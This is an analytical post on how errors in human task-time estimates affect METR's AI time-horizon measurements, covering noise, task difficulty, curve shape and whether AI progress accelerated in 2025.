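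In another, simpler test, Barry reduced every task length above eight hours to eight and refitted the curves. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Large overestimates for the longest tasks therefore aren't the main reason for the long horizons. The test doesn't rule out errors for shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task estimated at six hours.

### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

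Even perfectly measured human times wouldn't predict exactly which tasks an agent can do. Moss (2026) allowed for this by fitting an item-response model in which each task's difficulty is based on its human time plus a random term specific to that task. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Some of that difference must come from errors in the human times, because a task will look surprisingly hard if its recorded length is too short. Based on METR's noise figures, timing noise would account for roughly 8% of the variance that Moss found for a task with three successful baselines. Most of the variation between timed tasks therefore seems to be real. For a task whose length was estimated, errors in the human time could account for roughly 46% of the variance.

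This variation matters much more for 80% horizons than for 50% horizons. An 80% horizon could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks. The second is shorter because the model fails many of the unusually hard tasks. Zhao reports that the two 80% horizons differ by about a factor of ten in Moss's model, whereas the two 50% horizons are the same.

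METR's curve uses all tasks of a given length, so its 80% horizon is closer to the second definition. Errors in human times add variation that isn't in the tasks, which makes this horizon too short. Barry built a similar statistical model that based its horizons only on timed tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. Other differences between the two statistical models probably contributed, because many of Barry's 50% horizons were longer too.

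### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Their more elaborate model also gives each task and task family its own difficulty and accounts for the fact that repeated runs by the same AI tend to have the same result.

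They tested both versions by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Each version predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves were nearly identical to the old one.

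Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, so their analysis can't show whether the flat stretch comes from the tasks or the timing. Neither random noise of the same size everywhere nor a fixed number of minutes spent reading instructions on every task would flatten just one part of the scale. Adding five minutes to tasks of 1 and 25 minutes gives 6 and 30, which cuts the ratio between them from 25 to 5, so difficulty would rise more steeply with recorded time. Reading time could flatten the curve if it varied widely between tasks for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

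Whatever its cause, the flat stretch matters more for interpreting horizons than for deciding whether they have grown exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that they have. A model needs only a fairly small improvement to cross the flat stretch, so rapid horizon growth in that range is weak evidence of rapid progress. The models of 2025 were already above it, so it can't explain why those models' horizons grew so quickly.

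### A result that depends on the source of the times

Zhao studies whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task, and the conclusion changes with how researchers obtained the human times. Zhao compares the chance that an agent succeeds once with the chance that it succeeds in two separate runs of the same task.

If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of human time, an agent would be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. The curve for double successes would then lie one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for single successes. If the risk rises during a task, the gap is smaller than one doubling, because the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than a repeat of the first.

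The table shows how many of the strongest models had a gap whose 95% confidence interval was entirely below one doubling.

| Tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only tasks with timed baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated lengths | – | 0 of 6 |

There seems to be good evidence that the risk rises when all the TH1.1 tasks are used, but not for any model when the timed or estimated tasks are used alone. This must be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also change. The median gap across all the models Zhao could analyze was 0.66 doublings with all tasks, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only estimated ones.

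Oddly, the result for all tasks isn't between the other two. The three medians cover slightly different sets of models, which may explain some of this. Combining the groups could also create a pattern that neither has alone, since estimated lengths are much more common among long tasks. Zhao considers the mixture of tasks and errors in human times as possible causes, but can't tell which is responsible.

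Classical error alone would widen the gap and so hide a rising risk. Zhao calculates that the gap would be 5.8% too wide with noise as large as METR found in single baselines, and 10.9% too wide with noise as large as METR found in estimates. These biases are too small to explain the difference between 0.66 and 0.98.

### Did progress speed up in 2025?

METR considers the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, one of the most important results of the 2025 paper, and thinks errors in human times would have little effect on it. But most of the longer tasks have no baselines. In the same note, METR reports a point made by Tom Cunningham, who works there, that if the estimated lengths of these tasks are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

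Errors in human times can matter little for the long-term trend and still matter for the recent acceleration. From 2019 to 2025, horizons grew more than a thousandfold, so a twofold error in the longest horizons hardly changes the average growth rate. The same error has a larger effect on the recent acceleration, which depends on a much smaller increase. METR says horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

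| Error in the horizon at the end of the nine months | True growth | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 12-fold | 2.5 months |
| Correct | 6-fold | 3.5 months |
| 1.4 times too long | 4.3-fold | 4.3 months |
| Twice too long | 3-fold | 5.7 months |
| 2.5 times too long | 2.4-fold | 7.1 months |

If the final time horizon were 2.5 times too long and the starting one were correct, horizons would have grown no faster than doubling every seven months.

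An error that large seems unlikely. Many of the tasks that determine a horizon of around five hours are shorter than eight hours, and METR timed people on most tasks in that range. In the invented example near the start, doubling the lengths of the two longest of four tasks made the horizon only about 1.4 times too long, and an error of that size would still leave a doubling time of 4.3 months. Barry's eight-hour cap also had only a modest effect.

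But none of these tests directly addresses Cunningham's point. SIMEX and the 2025 noise test assume that errors have no consistent direction, and the cap only affects the part of each length above eight hours. The direction of any consistent error is also unclear. Paying testers by the hour could make estimates too long, while basing estimates on successful attempts at similar tasks could make them too short. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain than the long-run trend.

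### Which claims survive

| Claim | Same factor on every task | Random noise | Error that grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons have grown enormously since 2019 | Unaffected | Survives | Survives: with a tenfold error, growth is still about 330-fold |
| The long-run doubling time is about seven months | Unaffected | Survives: probably less than 10% too short | Mostly survives: a twofold error changes it by 7% or 8% |
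| Progress sped up in 2025 | Unaffected | Probably survives, but noise may exaggerate it | Could fail if recent horizons are about 2.5 times too long |
| Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours | Wrong by that factor | May be about 1.6 times too long | Wrong by the error at that length |
| One model has a longer horizon than another | Unaffected | Survives unless they are close | Usually survives |

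Comparisons between models are fairly reliable because METR uses the same task lengths for all of them. They are less reliable when a model does unusually well on a few tasks with doubtful lengths. In Barry's note for METR, excluding the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, whose lengths METR sets at eight hours. If people needed only four hours for those tasks, Opus 4.6 would lose much more of its horizon than other models.
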